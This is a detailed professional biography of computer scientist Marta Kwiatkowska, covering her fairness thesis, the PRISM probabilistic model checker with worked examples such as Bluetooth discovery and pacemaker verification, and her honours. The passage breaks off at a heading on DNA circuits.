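# Marta Kwiatkowska: a professional biography

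## Education and posts in Kraków, Leicester and Birmingham, to 2007

Marta Kwiatkowska (born 1957) is a Polish-born computer scientist, Professor of Computing Systems at the University of Oxford and a Fellow of Trinity College there. She develops mathematical methods for checking that computer systems behave as they should. According to the Royal Society's *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska FRS*, she became known for the theory and practice of checking systems that involve chance, and she now works on the safety of automated decisions in artificial intelligence.

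The general name for this kind of work is formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that a system meets a stated requirement. Toshna Rane contrasts it with testing in *Trailblazers in Computing*, a profile for the European women's network of the Association for Computing Machinery. A tester runs a program on some inputs and checks the output, so testing misses any failure that occurs only on an untried input. A proof covers every case, but only for the requirement as written and the system as described.

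Model checking is automatic formal verification. An engineer writes a model that lists the system's possible states and the steps between them. A program then explores every state the system can reach from its initial state and checks the requirement in each one. If it finds a violation, it can usually print the steps that led to it.

Concurrent programs, which run at the same time, are especially hard to check. Suppose two programs each add £10 to an account that holds £100. Each reads the balance, adds ten and writes the result back. If one finishes before the other starts, the account ends at £120. If both read the balance before either writes, both write £110, and the account is £10 short. Each program works correctly alone, and the error depends on their relative speed, so a tester may see a thousand correct runs and miss it. The number of cases also grows very quickly with the number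 of programs. Two programs of ten steps each can mix their steps in 184,756 different orders, and a third ten-step program raises the count to more than five trillion.

### Studies and posts

Kwiatkowska first heard of computer science at school in Poland. In LGfL's *Marta Kwiatkowska*, an interview for British schools, she says that she was good at mathematics but did not see herself as a mathematician. The teacher of her maths club explained the binary system and said that a subject called computer science used it. Kwiatkowska looked the subject up in a library encyclopedia and found programming languages there, including one spelled "Argo" in the interview (presumably Algol). She decided that she wanted to study programming.

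She took her BSc and MSc in computer science at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, and her PhD at the University of Leicester, as the University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska* records. Academia Europaea's *Marta Z. Kwiatkowska*, her entry at the European academy of which she is a member, gives the dates of her posts:

| Years | Post | University |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1988 | Assistant Professor | Jagiellonian University, Kraków |
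| 1984–1986 | Research Scholar | Leicester |
| 1986–1994 | Lecturer in Computer Science | Leicester |
| 1994–1998 | Lecturer in Computer Science | Birmingham |
| 1998–2001 | Reader in Semantics for Concurrency | Birmingham |
| 2001–2007 | Professor of Computer Science | Birmingham |

The Kraków and Leicester dates overlap from 1984 to 1988, and Academia Europaea does not explain why. The Kraków post began nine years before Leicester awarded Kwiatkowska her PhD in 1989. She told LGfL that she was a junior assistant professor in Poland before she moved to Britain to study for a doctorate, which fits the dates in the table. By the time she received the doctorate, she had been a lecturer at Leicester for three years. A widely read online encyclopedia puts the assistant professorship after the doctorate, which contradicts its own dates.

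### The thesis on fairness

In *Fairness for Non-Interleaving Concurrency*, Kwiatkowska (1989) used a non-interleaving model to study what it means for a concurrent system to give each of its parts a turn.

Concurrent programs are often described by interleaving. In Alur and Henzinger's description (*Finitary Fairness*, 1998), one of the processes able to act carries out a single indivisible instruction at each step, so a run of the whole system is a sequence of actions. If two processes share nothing, and one repeats an action *a* while the other repeats an action *b*, the two actions are independent and might as well happen at the same moment. An interleaving model still has two different runs, *ab* and *ba*, as if the system had chosen which action should go first, though it made no such choice.

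Kwiatkowska instead took concurrency and causality as basic notions, and built on the traces of the Polish computer scientist Antoni Mazurkiewicz. To define them, one lists the actions and specifies which pairs are independent, meaning that neither affects the other. No action is independent of itself. Two strings of actions are equivalent if swapping neighbouring independent actions can turn one into the other. A trace is a whole class of equivalent strings. In the example, *ab* and *ba* make up one trace, and *aab*, *aba* and *baa* make up another, so only the number of *a*'s and *b*'s matters. If both processes also take part in an action *c*, say to hand over a result, then *abc* and *bac* still belong to the same trace, but *acb* belongs to a different one, because *b* cannot move past *c*. For two ten-step programs that share nothing, all 184,756 orders make up one trace.

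In her thesis, Kwiatkowska also needed machines that generate such behaviour, and she took these from Mike Shields of the University of Kent. An ordinary automaton accepts strings, but Shields showed in *Automata-Theoretic Models of Parallelism* (1988) how extra structure allows an automaton to accept traces. In the asynchronous transition systems that Kwiatkowska used, that structure is again the independence of actions. If a system can do *a* and then an independent action *b*, it can also do *b* and then *a*, and it ends in the same state.

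Fairness concerns infinite runs, since in a finite run a neglected process may just be waiting. The definition by swaps does not work for infinite runs, because *abab…* and *baba…* should count as the same behaviour, but no finite number of swaps turns one into the other. Kwiatkowska solved this with an ordering that applies directly to finite and infinite strings. Roughly, one string is below another if everything that has happened by any finite point in the first has also happened, in the same causal order, by some finite point in the second. Two strings represent the same trace if each is below the other, as is the case for *abab…* and *baba…*.

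She proved that the finite and infinite traces together form a domain, an ordered structure in which every growing sequence of partial behaviours has a limit. They also form what she called an infinitary monoid, which has a well-behaved operation for joining traces end to end. Both results generalise the French computer scientist Maurice Nivat's earlier work on infinite strings. If no two actions are independent, every trace is a string, and her structures become the ones he had worked out.

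The ordering can be used to define fairness. Consider the run *aaaa…*, in which the first process acts forever and the second never does. As a string it is complete, because it is infinite and has no end at which to add anything, but as a trace it is incomplete, because it is strictly below *abab…*, which contains just as many *a*'s and also some *b*'s. The same is true of *baaa…*, where the second process gets only one turn. In a journal paper of the same year, *Event Fairness and Non-Interleaving Concurrency*, Kwiatkowska took fairness to mean that no concurrent part of the system waits indefinitely. She derived a class of fairness notions and showed that a run satisfies the weakest of them exactly when it is maximal in the trace ordering, meaning that nothing more can be added to it. The ordering therefore excludes *aaaa…* without the separate fairness condition that an interleaving model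 needs.

Whether a run is fair also depends on what counts as a process. If the two processes in the example are counted as one, *aaaa…* is fair, because the combined process never stops. Kwiatkowska called each way of dividing a system into processes a process structure, and ordered these structures from coarse to fine. For any process structure, each process can be given its own log, which leaves out the actions it takes no part in. The string *abc* gives the logs *ac* and *bc*, and so does *bac*, while *acb* gives *ac* and *cb*. She proved that comparing logs always gives the same result as comparing traces. Each process structure also yields an unconditional fairness property, which requires every process to take infinitely many turns whatever the circumstances. These properties form a lattice, meaning that any two have a closest common weakening and a closest common strengthening.

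Kwiatkowska also showed how fairness relates to other kinds of requirement. Computer scientists treat a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a violation shows after finitely many steps. A progress property requires that something good eventually happens. Some progress properties, such as "*b* happens at least once", become true at a definite moment. Infinitary ones, such as "*b* happens again and again without end", concern the infinite run as a whole. Kwiatkowska used topology, the mathematics of nearness and limits, to separate these kinds of property for traces. She proved that fairness properties are a subclass of the infinitary progress properties. She also proved that this subclass is closed under arbitrary union, which means that the runs satisfying at least one of any collection of fairness properties also form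 a fairness property. Because fairness properties are infinitary, no test, however long, can expose unfairness, since even after a million *a*'s the next action may still be *b*.

Unconditional fairness is often too strict a requirement, since a process may have nothing to do. The thesis therefore ends by adding conditions on when a process is entitled to a turn, which Kwiatkowska called strength predicates. Under weak fairness, a process that is continuously able to act from some point on must eventually act. Strong fairness is stricter because it also covers a task that is "enabled infinitely often, but allowing interruptions", in the words of *CCS: It's not Fair!*, a later paper on a well-known notation for concurrent processes.

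Weak and strong fairness differ when processes compete. Suppose that the second process needs a lock before it can do *b*, and that the first keeps taking and releasing the lock. The second process is repeatedly able to act, but only until the first takes the lock again. A run in which it never gets the lock is therefore weakly fair but not strongly fair. In the example without a lock, the second process is always able to act, so *aaaa…* is neither weakly nor strongly fair. The framework also covers equifairness, which roughly requires the processes to keep returning to an equal number of turns, and state fairness, which applies the requirement to the states that the system revisits.

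Researchers still disagree about how much fairness to assume. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2019) classified the notions in the literature and argued that most are too restrictive for many applications. A fairness assumption excludes some infinite runs, and if the real system can follow one of those, a proof that relies on the assumption does not cover it. *CCS: It's not Fair!* gives the example of a process that at each turn either does *a* and starts again or does *b* and stops. Strong fairness guarantees that *b* eventually happens, but without it the process may choose *a* forever. Van Glabbeek and Höfner proposed a weaker assumption called justness, under which, roughly, any part of the system that can act must get to do so unless something it competes with intervenes. Kwiatkowska's minimal notion of 1989 seems close to this. In the example, *a* and *b* compete, so *b* cannot be added to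 an endless run of *a*'s, and the run counts as maximal and therefore fair.

### Collaborators, and the turn to probability

The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Marta Zofia Kwiatkowska* lists her thesis adviser as unknown. In July 1990 Leicester hosted a three-day workshop on the semantics of concurrency, the study of what concurrent programs mean mathematically. Kwiatkowska edited the proceedings with Shields and Rick Thomas, a colleague in Leicester's Computing Studies Department. Thomas recalls on his staff page, *Rick Thomas*, that the department merged with Mathematics in 1992.

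The editors described a field split between two approaches. Interleaving models were elegant and let one build the meaning of a large system from the meanings of its parts, but they made fairness hard to handle. Models based on causality handled fairness better but lacked that elegance and structure. The editors wanted the workshop to look for common ground. The thesis takes the second approach, so the weakness the editors admitted applies to it too.

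According to the dblp bibliography, Kwiatkowska worked in both traditions over the following years. In 1991 she and Bard Bloom compared traces with another causal model. With Iain Phillips she studied concurrency in CSP, a process notation from the interleaving tradition, and with Simon Ambler and Nicholas Measor she worked on a logic for describing how systems behave over time. Her 1994 paper with Doron Peled and Wojciech Penczek sorted the temporal properties of causal models into a hierarchy, a subject close to the last part of her thesis.

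She moved to Birmingham in 1994 and kept working on fairness. The University of Leicester's *Computer Science Seminars, 95-96* lists a talk by her and Michael Huth, also of Birmingham, on processes that may wait for any finite time but not for ever, a problem that Robin Milner had treated earlier. She then took up probability, publishing a paper with Gethin Norman in 1996 on the meaning of simple programs that make random choices, and several with Christel Baier in 1997 and 1998 on checking random systems automatically. One of the 1998 papers with Baier, *Model Checking for a Probabilistic Branching Time Logic with Fairness*, dealt with both subjects.

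Probability and fairness belong together because a calculation about chance can depend entirely on an assumption about fairness. Suppose one process tosses a coin until it shows heads, while a second does something unrelated. If the first process keeps getting turns, heads comes up eventually with probability 1. If the system is allowed never to run it, the guaranteed probability is 0.

Birmingham promoted her in 1998 to Reader, a British rank just below professor. Her title still included the subject of her thesis, semantics for concurrency. She became a professor in 2001 and was, she told LGfL, the first woman to hold a chair in computer science there. By then her group had begun PRISM, a program that automates such calculations, and she led its development at Birmingham until she left for Oxford in 2007.

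## The PRISM model checker and the honours it brought

PRISM is a program for probabilistic model checking, which computes how likely an event is, or how long it takes on average, in a system that involves chance. Kwiatkowska created PRISM with Gethin Norman and David Parker, who both worked with her at Birmingham. In *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), the three trace the method to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct and found this especially hard for concurrent programs.

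### How the method works

An engineer builds a model and states a property, and PRISM computes the probability that the property holds. For example, the model might describe a device that sends a message over a radio link, loses it with probability 0.1 on each attempt, and gives up after three attempts.

The model has five states: about to make the first, second or third attempt, delivered, and given up. From each of the first three, the system moves to "delivered" with probability 0.9. Otherwise it moves to the next attempt, or to "given up" after the third. A model like this, in which every step has a known probability, is called a Markov chain.

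The engineer writes the property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. In PRISM's version, `P>=0.99 [ F delivered ]` means that the message eventually arrives with probability at least 0.99. *Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2016) gives the example of an airbag that must open within 20 milliseconds of the trigger with probability at least 0.999.

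The engineer can work out the probability backwards, starting from the last attempt. With one attempt left, the message arrives with probability 0.9. With two left, the probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and with three it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999, so the device meets the requirement. If the device never gave up, there would be no last attempt to start from, and the probability *x* would have to satisfy *x* = 0.9 + 0.1*x*, which gives *x* = 1. A realistic model produces one such equation for every state, and PRISM solves them together by successive approximation. If the engineer assigns each step a quantity such as time or energy, similar equations give the average total.

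Now suppose there is a second channel, which loses 0.3 of its messages, and a scheduler picks the channel for each attempt in a way nobody knows. The model becomes a Markov decision process, in which some steps are random and others are choices whose probabilities are unknown. PRISM uses the worst choice in every state. Working backwards again gives 0.7, then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.973. The system can guarantee only 0.973, which is below the required 0.99.

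A simulation could easily miss this failure, because its programmer has to specify how the scheduler chooses. If the simulated scheduler tosses a fair coin before each attempt, the average loss is 0.2, the message arrives with probability 0.992, and the system seems to pass. Markov decision processes suit concurrent programs because the same difficulty arises there: nobody can usually say how likely one program is to act before another.

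Real models have far more than five states, and a table with a row for each soon outgrows a computer's memory. PRISM can store the model as a decision diagram instead. It encodes each state as a string of bits, and the diagram works like a flow chart that branches on one bit at a time and ends at a number, such as the probability of a step. Where two parts of the chart are identical, PRISM keeps one copy and links to it from both places, and it leaves out any bit that makes no difference. It can also calculate directly on the diagram, without writing out the table. A system built from many similar parts contains a lot of repetition, so its diagram can stay small even as the number of states grows enormously. *Probabilistic Contract Signing Protocol*, a page on PRISM's website, lists a model with about 640 trillion states whose diagram has 414,054 nodes. The diagram saves much less memory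 when a model is irregular. Kwiatkowska had helped to develop this approach before PRISM existed, in one of her 1997 papers with Christel Baier. Edmund Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, was also a co-author.

### The tool and its makers

Development of PRISM began at Birmingham in 1998 and the first public release came in 2001, according to *PRISM* (2024), a talk on the tool's history by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker. The program grew out of Parker's doctoral work. Norman, already Kwiatkowska's co-author, helped write many of the early analyses, including studies of the FireWire cable standard, wireless networks and ways for computers to reach agreement when some are faulty.

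The three kept collaborating after their time together at Birmingham. When they won a prize for PRISM in 2016, Kwiatkowska was at Oxford, Norman at Glasgow and Parker still at Birmingham, according to the University of Oxford's *PRISM creators win the 2016 HVC Award*. Parker has since moved to Oxford as well. In the 2024 talk they listed 38 contributors to the program, including themselves.

Versions 2.0 (2004) and 3.0 (2006) added a graphical interface, costs and a simulator. Version 4.0 (2011) added support for systems with real-time clocks, and a companion program, PRISM-games, followed in 2013 for models with several players. More recent versions also handle models whose probabilities are known only to within a range. PRISM is free and open source, and its download page gives the current version as 4.11, released on 9 October 2026.

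By early 2026 users had downloaded PRISM more than 100,000 times, and its bibliography listed 715 publications by people outside the team. The team had written about 250 more. These figures come from PRISM's makers, and they measure research use much better than industrial use. Some users do work in industry, including engineers at Fujitsu who used PRISM to plan how to move running virtual machines between computers. Their paper on the work won a conference prize in 2011. Other groups have applied PRISM to football tactics and to converting one type of human cell into another.

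### Bluetooth device discovery

Two Bluetooth devices have to find each other before they can communicate. *A Formal Analysis of Bluetooth Device Discovery* (2006), by Marie Duflot, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, calculates how long this can take.

The searching device runs through a list of 16 radio frequencies in 10 milliseconds, sending on two at a time and then listening for replies on the same two. It keeps repeating the list, and every 1.28 seconds it swaps some of the frequencies for others from a set of 32. The device that wants to be found listens on a single frequency for 11.25 milliseconds, sleeps for about 629 milliseconds and listens again. It also moves to a new frequency every 1.28 seconds. When it hears a message, it replies and then waits for a random time so that two devices that replied at once do not collide again.

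Duflot and her colleagues modelled one device of each kind as a Markov chain. The model has no scheduler, but nobody can know the state of the two clocks when the search begins, so the team covered all 17,179,869,184 possible starting states. They divided these into 32 groups and built a model of about 3.4 billion states for each. A first version had needed about 941 billion states. Most of the reduction came from treating each sleep of 2,012 clock ticks as a single step. Thanks to decision diagrams, a workstation with one gigabyte of memory could build each model in under a minute and check it in a second or two.

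The searching device receives a reply after 0.000625 seconds at best and 2.57 seconds at worst. In the worst case, the other device keeps listening on frequencies missing from the current list, sleeps four times and hears a message only on its fifth scan. This happens from 860,160 of the starting states, or about one in 20,000, so a simulation of a thousand random starts would probably miss it. For two replies, the worst average time is 5.18 seconds, which arises from only 518 starting states, or about one in 33 million.

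A device that has slept before its first reply is less likely to sleep before its second, so the waits for the two replies are not independent. The team also tested the shortcut of treating them as independent and found that the error was small. With all starting states equally likely, the shortcut gives a 45.5 per cent probability that the device sends both replies without sleeping, compared with the exact figure of 46.1 per cent.

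A comparison of two versions of the standard gave a more practical result. Under version 1.1, a device answered only every second message it heard, while under version 1.2 it also answers the first. With the same assumption about starting states, this change raised the chance that a device replies before it sleeps from 25 to 50 per cent.

These figures describe the model, and a real telephone may behave differently. The model has only one device waiting to be found, so replies never collide. It leaves out radio noise, assumes that the two clocks do not drift apart during the search, and fixes the listening cycle at 0.64 seconds, although the standard allows other values. A telephone in a crowded room could therefore take longer than 2.57 seconds without contradicting the result, and so could one whose manufacturer had implemented the standard wrongly. Only measurements on the real system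 can show whether the model fits. Such a check has been made in biology, where laboratory experiments later confirmed the results of a model of a cell signalling pathway that Kwiatkowska had studied with John Heath.

A model checker also covers only the cases it is given. In 2005 Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan conjectured which starting arrangement makes a certain randomised ring network take longest to settle, and probabilistic model checking supported the conjecture on the examples they tried. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a general proof took more than ten years.

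### A flaw in a contract-signing protocol

In their profiles of Kwiatkowska, the Royal Society and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences both credit this line of work with finding and correcting flaws in real-world protocols, but neither names a protocol. One documented case is a method for signing contracts that Shimon Even, Oded Goldreich and Abraham Lempel published in 1985. Norman and Vitaly Shmatikov analysed it in *Analysis of Probabilistic Contract Signing* (2006), which Kwiatkowska did not co-author. Shmatikov did his share of the work at the research institute SRI International.

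Suppose Alice and Bob want to sign a contract over a network, and neither wants to be bound while the other is still free. Each makes pairs of secret keys and publishes the contract encrypted under each key. Bob can hold Alice to the contract once he knows both keys in any one of her pairs, and vice versa. They begin by sending each other one key from every pair, using a procedure that picks the key at random and hides the choice from the sender. Then they reveal all their keys bit by bit, with Alice sending the first bit of every key, Bob doing the same, Alice sending the second bits, and so on.

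Norman and Shmatikov used PRISM to compute the probability that at some point Bob knows a complete pair and Alice does not, and found it to be 1. In the last round, Alice sends the final bit of every key before Bob has sent the final bit of any. If Bob stops there, he has Alice's commitment but she lacks his. His advantage is limited because Alice is only one bit short and can work it out. But if she is honest, she will first wait for the message Bob has not sent.

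The remedy is to send the bits in a different order. Norman and Shmatikov tried three other orders, looking for one that made each party about equally likely to end up at a disadvantage. In the fairest, both parties finish sending the first key of every pair before they start on the second keys, and Alice sends a single bit before Bob sends his first batch. When this order put Bob at a disadvantage, however, it left him there longer than the others did. They suggested reducing the delay by packing consecutive bits into one message.

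The analysis found a weakness that matters to anyone who might use the protocol with a dishonest partner, and it led to a better version. The word "flaw" needs some qualification, though, because Even, Goldreich and Lempel had not considered a party who quits early. "Real-world" is also generous for a protocol from the research literature.

The same paper contains a case in which the cheat has choices to make, so the model is a Markov decision process. In a protocol by Michael Ben-Or and others, a judge settles disputes only after an agreed date, so an honest signer may wait a long time to learn whether the contract is binding. Norman and Shmatikov examined a variant in which the judge answers at once. They found that a cheat who can delay the judge's messages to the other party can make an unfair outcome as likely as he wishes, short of certainty. The likelihood increases with the length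 of time he can delay them.

Researchers have used PRISM to find mistakes in calculations as well as in protocols. When Norman, Parker, Kwiatkowska and Sandeep Shukla used it to study a way of building reliable circuits from unreliable components, they found a flaw in an earlier analysis of the design.

### Prizes, fellowships and titles

Most of Kwiatkowska's honours are for the method as a whole, and a few single out the program.

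| Year | Honour | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Honorary doctorate, KTH Royal Institute of Technology, Stockholm | Driving the development of probabilistic and quantitative methods in computer science |
| 2016 | Fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery | Theory, practice and applications of probabilistic verification |
| 2016 | HVC Award, with Norman and Parker | Inventing, developing and maintaining PRISM |
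| 2018 | Royal Society Milner Award | Theory and practice of stochastic and quantitative model checking |
| 2019 | Fellow of the Royal Society | Contributions to model checking for probabilistic systems |
| 2019 | Lovelace Medal, BCS (the British Computer Society) | Research in probabilistic and quantitative verification, and leading PRISM's development |
| 2021 | Van Wijngaarden Award, CWI, Amsterdam | Research on preventing software faults |
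| 2023 | International Honorary Member, American Academy of Arts and Sciences | Election in computer science |
| 2024 | ETAPS Test-of-Time Tool Award, with Norman and Parker | PRISM |
| 2026 | Foreign member of the Polish Academy of Sciences | Work of importance to world science and international cooperation |

Kwiatkowska has won two prizes for PRISM alone, both shared with Norman and Parker. The HVC Award, from a verification conference in Haifa, is for the most influential work of the previous five years in formal verification, simulation and testing. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, gives its award to tools that have proved their worth over a long period. The ETAPS page *Rance Cleaveland Test-of-Time Tool Award* lists all three as winners.

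The Milner Award is the Royal Society's prize for outstanding achievement in computer science by a European researcher. The winner receives a bronze medal and £5,000, according to the Royal Society's *Milner Award and Lecture*, and Microsoft Research supports the prize. Kwiatkowska was the first woman to win it, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska announced as Milner Award Medallist*. From 2021 to 2024 she chaired the committee that recommends the winners. She gave her prize lecture, on self-driving cars, in November 2018. She had also given a Milner Lecture in 2012, which was unrelated to the award, though both are named after the computer scientist Robin Milner.

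CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, gives the Van Wijngaarden Award every five years. The statistician Susan Murphy also received one in 2021, for work on decisions in health care.

Kwiatkowska became a Fellow of the British Computer Society in 2008 and a member of Academia Europaea in 2011. In 2017 the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science and the Polish Society of Arts and Sciences Abroad each made her a fellow. In 2020 she became a fellow of ELLIS, a European network for machine learning, and the President of Poland awarded her the title of professor. The Polish Academy of Sciences elected her to its technical sciences section in 2026.

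## Oxford, Trinity College and the VERIWARE project

In 2007 Kwiatkowska left Birmingham for Oxford. Academia Europaea lists her as Professor of Computing Systems and Fellow of Trinity College from that year. She told LGfL that she was Oxford's first female professor of computer science. The University of Oxford's *From the pioneers to now*, a history of women in the department, calls her its "first female Statutory Professor", the first woman to hold one of its established chairs. A woman, Joan Walsh, had earned the department's first doctorate 47 years earlier.

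Kwiatkowska's chair is a university post, while her fellowship gives her a place at Trinity, one of Oxford's self-governing colleges, which admit undergraduates and teach them in small groups. The *Trinity College Report 2024-25* (2025) lists her as a member of the Governing Body, through which the President and most of the Fellows run the college. Her entry gives her chair but no college office, such as Vice-President or Librarian. The tutor in computer science is David Parker, her co-author on PRISM. Professors may still teach some undergraduates. The physiologist Frances Ashcroft, who retired from Trinity that year, took final-year students into her laboratory for their research projects. The report's news of Kwiatkowska is mostly about work outside the college, including her election to the Royal Society's Council, but it also mentions an interview with her that Polish television filmed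 at Trinity.

### Software that never finishes

VERIWARE was Kwiatkowska's first ERC Advanced Grant, which the European Research Council awards to established researchers for their own projects. The University of Oxford's *Veriware*, an account for general readers from the start of the project, puts the award at just over €2 million over five years. The university's project page, *VERIWARE*, gives the dates as 1 May 2010 to 30 April 2016, which is six years.

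The name VERIWARE comes from "everyware", the writer Adam Greenfield's word for computers hidden in ordinary objects such as cars, telephones and refrigerators. Manufacturers had already recalled products because of faults in the software these computers run. The software in a car or a pacemaker keeps reading its sensors and reacting for as long as it has power, whereas a program that sorts a list takes an input, produces an output and stops.

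Model checking could already deal with endless runs, the subject of Kwiatkowska's thesis. The new difficulty was the environment in which devices operate. A device may share a radio band with devices whose owners want something different. It may control a physical quantity that changes continuously, such as the voltage in heart muscle or the glucose in blood. Other devices come and go, so a model that was accurate at the factory may be wrong a month later. In her proposal, published by CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, Kwiatkowska argued that existing quantitative methods could not handle such conditions.

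### Stochastic games

The worst-case calculation for a Markov decision process is too pessimistic when the device makes some of the choices itself. A stochastic game is a model with random steps in which several players, each with its own goal, choose actions.

Suppose the earlier radio device, with three attempts and two channels that lose 0.1 and 0.3 of its messages, has a neighbour that occupies one channel before each attempt and raises the loss there to 0.5. The device can see which channel is occupied and use the other. At worst, the neighbour occupies the better channel every time, which leaves a loss of 0.3 and a guaranteed probability of 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 that the message arrives. If the engineer instead treats every choice as hostile, including the device's own, both devices use the same channel each time and the probability is only 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. With a requirement of 0.95, the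 engineer would then reject a device that meets it.

The second calculation also produces a rule for the device, which is to use the channel that the neighbour has left free. Computing such a rule automatically, with a guarantee that it meets the requirement, is called strategy synthesis. The VERIWARE team wrote PRISM-games, the companion program to PRISM, to do this. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, it can handle several goals at once and plot the trade-off between them, for example how much reliability a device must give up to save a given amount of energy. It can also work out a strategy for each component of a large system separately, using stated assumptions about the others, and then combine the strategies. The team tried it on sensor networks, electricity grids and autonomous systems.

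### Pacemakers and model hearts

A normal heartbeat starts in the sinus node, the heart's natural pacemaker. Its electrical signal makes the two upper chambers, the atria, contract. The signal then passes slowly through a second node, which gives the blood time to move down into the two lower chambers, the ventricles. When the signal reaches the ventricles, they contract and pump the blood out. A common type of artificial pacemaker has two leads, one in an atrium and one in a ventricle. Each lead can sense a beat or deliver a pulse, and the software is essentially a set of timers that determine when a pulse is due.

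Nobody can check these timers by looking at the software alone, because the pacemaker and the heart form a closed loop. A sensed beat restarts a timer, and a pulse from the pacemaker changes when the heart next beats. A proof about heart rate therefore needs models of both the heart and the device, with signals passing between them.

Chen, Diciolla, Kwiatkowska and Alexandru Mereacre, also of Oxford, built such a loop in *Quantitative Verification of Implantable Cardiac Pacemakers* (2012). They took their pacemaker model from Zhihao Jiang and others, who had based it on descriptions by the manufacturer Boston Scientific. Jiang's team had checked it against a heart model that could beat at any moment within set limits, which allowed rhythms that no real heart produces. Chen and colleagues used a more realistic heart model, by Gari Clifford and others, that can switch at random between normal,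 slow and fast rhythms.

They required between 60 and 100 beats in every minute. The pacemaker raised a slow heart from 43 beats a minute to 69. They then let the heart switch rhythm every 30 seconds. It started normal with probability 0.4, slow with 0.3 and fast with 0.3, and at each switch it became normal with probability 0.9 and slow or fast with 0.05 each. Over three periods, the pacemaker raised the probability of a good rhythm from 0.324 to 0.632.

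Readers can reproduce both numbers by hand. The probability that the heart is normal throughout is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. If slow periods also count as good, because the pacemaker corrects them by adding beats, the probability is 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.632. Fast periods still count as bad because a pacemaker cannot remove beats. The team chose the switching probabilities for the experiment, so the figures show that the method works but do not estimate any patient's risk.

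A check of this kind can show that a setting is unsafe, but not which one to use instead. In *Synthesising Optimal Timing Delays for Timed I/O Automata* (2014), Diciolla, Kim and colleagues therefore had the computer search for the delays. Their method relied partly on random sampling and could miss cases. In *Synthesising robust and optimal parameters for cardiac pacemakers* (2015), Kwiatkowska, Mereacre, Nicola Paoletti and Andrea Patanè replaced the sampling with a systematic search.

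Their loop of heart and pacemaker has 11 components. In the main experiment the sinus node fires only every 1,500 milliseconds, or 40 times a minute. Successive beats of the ventricles must always come between 500 and 1,000 milliseconds apart, which is 60 to 120 beats a minute. The computer had to choose two delays, each between 10 and 2,000 milliseconds. One, the lower rate interval, determines how long the pacemaker waits for a beat before it sends a pulse. The other stops it from pacing the ventricles too soon.

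Many pairs of delays are safe, so the team looked first for those with the widest margin for error. Among these they wanted the pair that used the least energy or, in a second version, kept the flow of blood closest to a target. The search for the margin works by elimination:

1. The program picks the pair of delays that lies furthest from any pair it already knows to be unsafe.
2. It looks within that margin for a pair that would break the requirement.
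3. If it finds one, it tries to rule out a whole region around it, for instance all longer delays as well, and goes back to the start.
4. If it finds none, it lengthens the run of heart and pacemaker by one step and checks again.

For the slow heart, the program chose a lower rate interval of 770 milliseconds, or about 78 beats a minute. Either delay, or both, could be off by up to 240 milliseconds without breaking the requirement. For a second heart, in which the signal travels too slowly from the atria to the ventricles, it chose 750 milliseconds, with a tolerance of 250. (A figure caption in the paper swaps the two tolerances.) The second result makes sense because 750 is halfway between 500 and 1,000. The standard setting of 1,000 milliseconds was also safe for both hearts, but it corresponds to 60 beats a minute, the bottom of the permitted range, so it leaves much less room for a longer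 delay.

Energy use differed far more than the delays did. The team counted two units for each pulse to the atria and three for each pulse to the ventricles. The pacemaker used 158 units a minute for the slow heart and 400 for the heart with the conduction fault, which is the total for 80 beats if it has to pace both chambers every time.

The guarantee covers only runs of 20 steps. One heartbeat takes several steps, so the guarantee holds for a few beats, not for the years a pacemaker spends in the body. Even for runs this short, finding the margin for the slow heart took about two hours. Kwiatkowska and colleagues left validation of the results by cardiologists to future work.

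### From one heart to a particular patient

Each of those two experiments used a single heart with fixed properties, but patients' hearts differ. To deal with this, the team's HeartVerify framework includes a collection of heart models written in Simulink, a widely used engineering program. Chen, Diciolla and colleagues describe one of them in *A Simulink Hybrid Heart Model for Quantitative Verification of Cardiac Pacemakers*. It represents the heart at the level of its cells and can be adjusted to a patient's data. In *Estimation and Verification of Hybrid Heart Models*, Barbot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2015) also aimed to create a personal model, and they derived the range of its settings from patients' records.

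Personal models matter most for rate-adaptive pacemakers, which speed up the heart during exercise when it fails to do so itself. The right settings depend on the patient's age, lifestyle and tolerance of fast pacing. According to the poster *closed loop quantitative verification of rate adaptive pacemakers*, a doctor could find them only through long exercise tests, which a heart patient may be unable to bear. Paoletti, Patanè and Kwiatkowska worked on testing the settings on a model of the patient instead.

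The European Research Council paid for part of this through a second grant, VERIPACE, which ran from January to December 2014. It was a Proof of Concept grant, a type the council introduced in 2011 to find out whether ideas from its research projects had practical potential, according to the University of Oxford's *VERIPACE* (2013). Pacemaker batteries last five to six years on average, and each replacement means another operation. In the project description, *VERIPACE*, the team estimated that better settings could save the National Health Service £32 million, assuming that hospitals would use them.

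### Checking a system while it runs

A check before release cannot cover later changes, so the VERIWARE team also worked on repeating the check while a device is running. The repeated check must be fast, because the device cannot stop for an hour while a computer solves the whole model again.

A changed model often does not need to be checked again from scratch. In the radio example with a single channel, PRISM works backwards from the last attempt and gets 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 for the third, second and first attempts. If interference then raises the probability of loss on the first attempt from 0.1 to 0.4, the values for the second and third attempts still hold. Only the first has to be recalculated: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.996, which still meets a requirement of 0.99. The team's extension of PRISM applies the same idea to large models, rebuilding and re-checking only what each change affects.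 The time saved depends on where the change falls, since interference on the last attempt would alter all three values.

The team also developed what they called permissive controllers. An ordinary strategy prescribes one action in each situation, and if that action becomes impossible, someone has to compute a new strategy. A permissive controller offers several actions wherever all are good enough, so the device can switch at once. For models too large to solve in full, the team added machine learning to the search for a controller.

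### DNA circuits

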